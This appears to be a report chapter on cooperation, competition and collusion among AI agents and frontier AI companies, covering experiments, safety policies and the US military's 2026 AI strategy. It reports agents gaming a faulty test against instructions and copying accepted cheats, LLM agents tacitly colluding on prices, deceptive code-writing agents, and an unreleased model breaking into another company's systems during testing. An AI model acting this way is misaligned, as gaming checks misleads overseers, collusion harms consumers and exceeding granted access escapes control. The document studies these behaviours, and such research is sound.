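Agents can also lower one another's standards when they have nothing to compete for. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, along with instructions not to game the tests and to report any task it could not complete as specified.

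Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' latest code, which labeled the submissions that an automatic check had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

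Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. When agents also read a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

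Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they arrived before the system had accepted anything. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file was unlabeled, and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one agent was designed to cheat and 64 were designed to be honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time if they didn't.

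The cheating habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. Of those shown an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But when new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so starting a new conversation seems to remove most of the effect.

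The 94% figure is for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which supplied four fifths of all the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The temptation to cheat was unusually strong because honest work could never pass. No agent gained at another's expense, so these teams were not in a prisoner's dilemma. They were more like the managers DiMaggio and Powell described, who copy whatever seems to have worked for someone else.

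### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Firms that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits their customers. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In a simulated market that economists often use, both firms charge $1.47 in the one-round equilibrium and earn about $22 each. If both charged $1.92, as a monopolist who owned both firms would, each would earn $34. But if one firm cut its price to $1.66, it would earn $41 and the other would earn $20.

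If the firms compete repeatedly, the threat of going back to $1.47 can keep both prices at $1.92. This works when the discount factor is above about 0.4, according to the grim-trigger formula.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can find such strategies by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation includes the prices both firms charged recently. After each round, it updates the value of the price it has just charged:

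new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but it sometimes tries one at random. If price cuts lead to less profitable rounds later, their values fall and the program cuts prices less often.

The programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would be impractical for most firms in a real market.

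Language models can arrive at high prices without that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, wrote notes for its next turn and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Agents warned not to undermine profitability earned close to a monopolist's profits. Agents told that lower prices usually sell more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A later version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2.

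Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the run. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. Fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, was therefore part of the reason prices stayed high.

Such agents can coordinate on more than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided markets between themselves without communicating.

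*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other, though it doesn't show whether they had learned to collude or someone had designed them to follow a rival's price. Real markets contain obstacles to collusion that simulations often leave out. In the model from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent gains more from a quick price cut.

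Competition law is hard to apply to collusion that involves no agreement. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that competition policy typically targeted only explicit agreements. Officials have since put more responsibility on the firms that use the software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what the department expects of a company's compliance programme, not a ban on high prices that algorithms reach independently. A ban on instructions to collude would not cover the agents in this experiment, because their instructions looked harmless.

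Keeping the code of pricing programs secret may help prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that such programs will inevitably collude if they can periodically read each other's code.

### Programs that read each other's code

A person can't inspect a rival's intentions, but a program can read another program's code, run it before choosing a move, or play against an exact copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain how this could make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

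An agent facing its own copy might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it, supports this reasoning. Causal decision theory rejects it, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting brings more whatever the copy does. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969.

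The argument is easier to settle when programs can read each other's code, because one can study their owners' choices instead. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before cooperating or defecting. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, so Bob gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same is true for Alice, so neither can do better by switching programs, even if they don't trust each other and will never meet again.

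This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs must match exactly. If Bob's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though both owners wanted to cooperate. Software from different companies would almost never match.

One sturdier program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will both find a proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate", and a proof of it would make both cooperate.

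Another program, εGroundedFairBot, simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Two of these would simulate each other endlessly, so each has a 1% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. That chance applies at every level of the chain, which therefore ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real programs, which both cooperate. The two programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector averages 1.04 when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

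Reading code has been less useful in practice than in theory. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but analysing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at predicting from a strategy's code whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

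Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write their own programs. The agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own ten times. Some had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than those opponents.

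When simulated agents played the prisoner's dilemma and successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over the population, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

It is unclear how much reading code contributed to cooperation. Each program played ten rounds, so it could retaliate against defection in later rounds, and after the first version the programs relied much less on reading their opponent's code and more on variants of tit for tat. Reading code also helps only if the program shown is the one that runs. A language model's own behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which another agent can't read as it would a short program.

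### Contracts, mediators and stronger reasoning

Agents that can't read each other can still bind themselves with a contract. The inspector's fine of 3 in the earlier example turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a contract instead makes a lone defector pay the 3 to the player who cooperated, the defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the other player's rises from 0 to 3. A player then gets 3 by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and 2 or 1 by defecting, so cooperation dominates.

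A mediator can help without any payments. Each player can let the mediator choose for them. If both do, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. It brings 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same result as defecting if the other player doesn't.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts or mediators themselves. In the results below, 0% means everyone got the payoff from mutual defection, and 100% means everyone got the payoff from mutual cooperation.

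| What the researchers added | Average result | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Partner's record, with the records of past partners | 23% | – |
| Partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from simulations in which users gradually switch to models that score better. Without a remedy, this selection drives out the few cooperators, as in the evolutionary model of Moloch. With a contract, a mediator or repeated play, it favours models that can cooperate.

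Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information also reduced cooperation, perhaps because they handled long histories poorly.

Whether stronger reasoning raises or lowers cooperation seems to depend on the rules of the game. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models cooperated less than others. In their own one-round games, the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. With a mediator, the order reversed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87% with reasoning and 85% without, while GPT-4o scored only 24%, largely because it often failed to delegate to the mediator. General ability mattered much more than whether the model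 reasoned before answering.

The one-round results don't show that newer models are selfish by nature, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting. Models cooperated far more often in the stories that Cobben and colleagues wrote. Tewolde and colleagues also enforced every contract automatically, whereas companies would need a court, and two states often have no court that both accept.

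Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools can support collusion. The two firms charging $1.92 could sign a contract that requires either one to pay the other $8 if it cuts its price. A firm that cut to $1.66 would then make $33 instead of $41, which is less than the $34 it makes by staying at $1.92. But this contract would be an explicit agreement, unlike the tacit collusion in the pricing experiments, and competition law already targets such agreements.

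## AI companies whose safety rules depend on their competitors

The contracts that got AI agents to cooperate worked because the researchers enforced them automatically. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, make many safety promises that no outsider enforces. They publish these promises in documents called frontier safety policies, which they can rewrite. By spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which a competitor's behaviour could change their own safety requirements.

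### What the companies promise

In a frontier safety policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. It also sets out the safeguards such a model needs, which might include filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model. The company promises to hold the model back if the safeguards are missing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

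Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

The 2025 version sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

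| Date | Policy | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | A promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Procedures for tracking and preventing catastrophic risks |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Capability levels, each with its own safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Security as a "collective-action problem" |
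| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Permission to lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Promises to delay that depend on what competitors do |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Rivals' weak safeguards as a factor in accepting risk |

### How competitors entered the rules

Google DeepMind (2025) argued that one company's security is worth much less to society if the others don't match it. A thief who can't copy a well-guarded model may be able to copy an equally capable one from a competitor.

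Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) went further by allowing the company to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could achieve less. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause within a day.

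OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions, though less conspicuously. When its internal advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. It isn't clear that the conditions on lowering safeguards apply to that judgement.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier policy as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections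 would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their safety. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and one of them is careless, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

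If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must also publish an analysis of how it compares with those companies and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers competitors when deciding how much misuse risk to accept. The framework states that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." Google DeepMind can also accept security that matches what other companies give comparable models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to stay ahead. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI,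 says the framework does not make clear who can block a release or when outside experts would take part.

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, where a careful company pauses and others race past it, "has not yet arisen". It rewrote its policy before that happened because it expected rivals to defect. In the theory of repeated games, that expectation alone can end cooperation.

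Competition doesn't explain every change. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. In 2025, it stopped requiring one level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that theft by staff hardly affected the risks in question. Between February and July 2026, it issued five versions of the policy, one of which strengthened oversight by letting the Trust demand outside reviews. An organisation that revises its rules this often could make them much stricter or much looser through a series of individually reasonable changes.

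Critics of the 2026 rewrite worry more about its effect on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. It is easier to be honest about goals than commitments when nobody knows what the next model will need. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to predict what Anthropic will do, and it can predict less from a goal than from a commitment.

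### What a competitor clause does to the game

Suppose two companies choose between strict and weak safeguards, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If its rival chooses weak safeguards, a company that has promised to stay strict whatever happens gets 0, while a company with a clause that lets it match the rival gets 1.

The clause also changes the rival's calculation, because it works like tit for tat. A rival that weakens its safeguards gets the payoff of 5 only until the other company responds, so the clause can deter a rival that cares enough about the future. It deters less if it takes a long time to confirm that the rival has weakened its safeguards.

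These payoffs leave out the public, which faces the companies' combined risk. Suppose each of three companies adds a 1% chance of catastrophe a year with strict safeguards, or 5% with weak ones.

| Safeguards | Separate risks | An attacker picks the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| All three strict | 3.0% | 1% |
| One weak, two strict | 6.9% | 5% |
| All three weak | 14.3% | 5% |

If the danger comes from attackers who can choose any model, strict safety rules at two companies achieve nothing once the third company's rules are weak, and a competitor clause spares the two a pointless sacrifice. But if the danger is that each company might lose control of its own model, the risks are separate. One company's carelessness then raises the total risk from 3% to 6.9%, and the clause lets the others raise it to 14.3% by relaxing their own rules.

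Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company counts rivals' weak safeguards when it assesses misuse, but does not list them among its considerations for releasing models that can speed up AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all its risk categories, including AI that improves itself, and relies entirely on the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase to account for the difference.

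A rule that a company must stay safer than its worst competitor can also weaken its safeguards over time. Suppose that in each round a careless company sets its spending on safeguards 10% below a careful one's, and the careful company then sets its own 5% above the careless one's. If the careful company starts at 100, it is at 94.5 after one round and about 57 after ten, though it has been more protective than its rival the whole time. OpenAI's test of overall risk might stop this decline, but each cut may look too small to matter.

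Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has a different weakness, because it applies only if *all* of them are careful. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, there is a 66% chance that the promise applies. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that each one meets the standard. If every company adopted the same promise, they would be in a stag hunt, and all of them might stay lax while each waited for proof that the others were careful.

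Competition makes some safeguards harder to keep than others. OpenAI made continuous monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If computing power is the limit, a rival without monitoring could finish in ten months the work that takes OpenAI twelve.

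OpenAI accepted this cost without waiting for its competitors, and it also paused some training. It had a selfish reason to, since a model that escapes can damage the company that built it. Companies don't have that reason to adopt safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, because models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to document a training run's safety before continuing it. That rule would be stricter than the one it replaces, so the policies have not only become looser.

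### When AI does the research

Two months matter more if AI can speed up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and its newest model triples the speed of its research. The second company needs three months to match that model, and in that time the first makes nine months' worth of progress at the old speed. The first company is still three months ahead on the calendar, but its lead in capability has tripled. If each advance also speeds up the next, the lead keeps growing.

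This increases the temptation to defect. If defecting against a restrained rival yields 6 points more than mutual cooperation, rather than 2, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Progress is already fast enough to make small leads valuable. METR estimates the length of software task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models. At that rate, a company three months ahead has models that can handle tasks 78% longer than its rival's models can. If the doubling time were a year, the same lead would mean tasks 19% longer. Most of these tasks have answers a computer can check, so the results don't directly measure how much faster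 research is going.

The companies have tried to define the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated research. One sign of that would be several months in which improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. Three months at that speed would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a company that relied on this sign alone would recognise the danger late. OpenAI therefore also treats the arrival of a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as crossing the threshold.

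Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Its example of doubling is a field whose effective computing normally grows 9-fold each year, through bigger machines and better methods, and suddenly grows 81-fold in a year. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double progress. Experiments still need chips and time, which is the main reason to doubt that a small lead would grow without limit.

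Anthropic revised this definition twice between February and July 2026. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. It argued that such a trend might continue, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company could therefore depend heavily on automated research without reaching the threshold for its strongest promises.

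Outsiders would struggle to tell how close a company is to its own threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, may judge this partly from its internal record of speeding up research. A company has most reason to keep secret the measurements that would show a rival whether to worry.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

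The mechanism is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the public, like price competition between shops. Suppose two companies each make 10, and a safety practice costs 3 but attracts recruits worth 5 from a rival that lacks it.

| | The other doesn't adopt | The other adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't adopt** | 10 | 5 |
| **Adopt** | 12 | 7 |

Each company does better by adopting the practice, whatever the other does. Both end up with 7 instead of the 10 they would have had if neither adopted it, but the public gets two safer companies. If the practice costs 6, the first company to adopt it makes 9 instead of 10, so neither has a reason to go first. Recruits and customers can therefore push companies into cheap practices that are easy to see, such as publishing a risk report, but are less likely to get them to delay a profitable model for long.

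Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way, and he has a stake in the story. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides some independent support. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those Anthropic had introduced six months earlier. OpenAI also drew on Meta's framework in choosing which risks to track. This looks like the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, which can also spread loopholes. The same OpenAI framework contains its competitor clause, and ten months later Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors. Nothing shows that one clause caused the other, since all three companies faced the same rivals, which could explain both.

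A more basic objection is that a company has to build frontier AI to lead by example, which speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts this, writing that the strategy works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Each strong model Anthropic releases raises the standard its competitors have to meet, leaving them less time for their own safety work. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

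The record can't show whether AI is less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic, because that depends on how much later rivals would have built comparable models and how much less careful they would have been. It probably also depends on how much safety research would have been done in the extra time. Amodei's support for new limits on the pace of development suggests that he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough by itself.

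### What experts and employees think

Specialists outside the companies rank competition among the worst risks from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between companies or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, scored 3.49, and only dangerous capabilities scored as high.

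On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The 95% interval for competition runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. The experts estimated that practical steps by governments and companies would lower the chance to between 5% and 10% for competition, but that it would stay above 10% for dangerous capabilities.

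These figures count any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic harm, a much lower threshold than the alternative of a million deaths. The percentages shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap: a race does its damage by getting someone to release a dangerous model. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert opinion, not as measured frequencies. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, but thought that users and the public were the most exposed to them. A company that wrongly decides to weaken its safeguards therefore suffers only part of the resulting harm.

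In November 2026, after that survey, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't establish how common either view is.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use the models for research and extend its lead. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for models released to outsiders, though it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses of models that can automate research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Competitors would also struggle to match their safeguards to those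 on a model they had never seen.

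## The US military's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

AI companies loosen their safety rules partly because they fear their competitors will, but a powerful customer can also demand looser rules. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated January 9. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and ordered that suppliers' contracts permit "any lawful use" of their models. Seven weeks later, he moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused those terms.

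### The January memorandum

Hegseth wrote that in this race "speed wins", and told the department to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend, but Hegseth neither defined the term nor estimated either risk. He also compared moving fast only with moving slowly, and left out how adversaries might respond. Nicholson's 1903 railway memorandum similarly never considered that neither side might build. An internal order to commanders and buyers wouldn't be expected to include a plan for negotiations, but thousands of officials will now work from its description of the contest.

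The memorandum turns that description into rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Seven "Pace-Setting Projects", one of them on AI agents for managing battles | Show progress to senior officials every month, with a first demonstration by users within six months |
| Other AI projects | The department's AI office ranks them by speed and impact |
| New commercial models | Troops get them within 30 days of public release |
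| Future funding | Depends mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on missions |
| Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Face a budget review |
| Contracts for AI services | Include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days |

A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification, and he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

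These rules also create competition within the department. Suppose two teams build equally useful tools, but one spends two extra months looking for errors. That team ranks lower on speed, and its caution is rewarded only if the measure of impact reflects the errors it avoided. A unit worried about its budget also has a reason to use an AI system even if it doesn't help. These rules came from one official in one document, not from institutional drift, but drift could follow if the board waives one test after another, each for a sensible reason.

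### What remains of the earlier principles

In 2020 the department adopted five principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, describes a 2022 strategy that built on these principles. Under that strategy, one ethical review before purchase was not enough.

Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It is unclear how much of the older guidance will survive, or of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never required a person to approve every strike, and a secretary can rewrite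 it.

The Constitution, the law of war and the defence act that the president signed in December 2025 still bind the department, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duties they impose. Courtney reports that the act requires a policy on AI security and a team to set standards for performance, testing and ethical use.

### The case for speed and the case against it

One argument for the strategy is that slow software approval can leave soldiers using outdated AI against an adversary's working system. Courtney found that the army, navy and air force routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model that waits six months for approval will handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and a US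 commission warned in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share military knowledge.

Some of the delay doesn't make anyone safer, though. In Courtney's example, the air force certifies an AI tool that predicts engine failures, and the navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The navy's testers would start again, and they wouldn't even have to read the air force's results. A shared standard of evidence could save months without dropping a useful test, but the Barrier Removal Board only deals with obstacles one at a time. So speed and reliability conflict less than Hegseth's sentence about alignment implies.

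In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung write that the department judges success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact, though not of error. They also object that he gave no detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict, and that hitting targets quickly could draw attention away from why those targets were chosen.

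They cite the 1991 Gulf War as a warning about untested promises. After the war, the department and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons needed one bomb per target, but government auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs.

Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed forces prefer reliable and predictable systems, which limits how far they will trade safety for speed. That preference is probably stronger when a failure would kill their own soldiers than when it would kill foreign civilians. Abou-Elias and Hartung also fear an arms race. Systems that Washington considers protective could lead its rivals to rush their own into service, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

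### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts the two sides mostly accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it.

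In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who would decide if the department's plans changed than about its current plans.

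On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger and essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

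Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries | A 2018 law on security in government supply chains |
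| First order | March 26: blocks the government's measures | April 8: leaves the designation in place |
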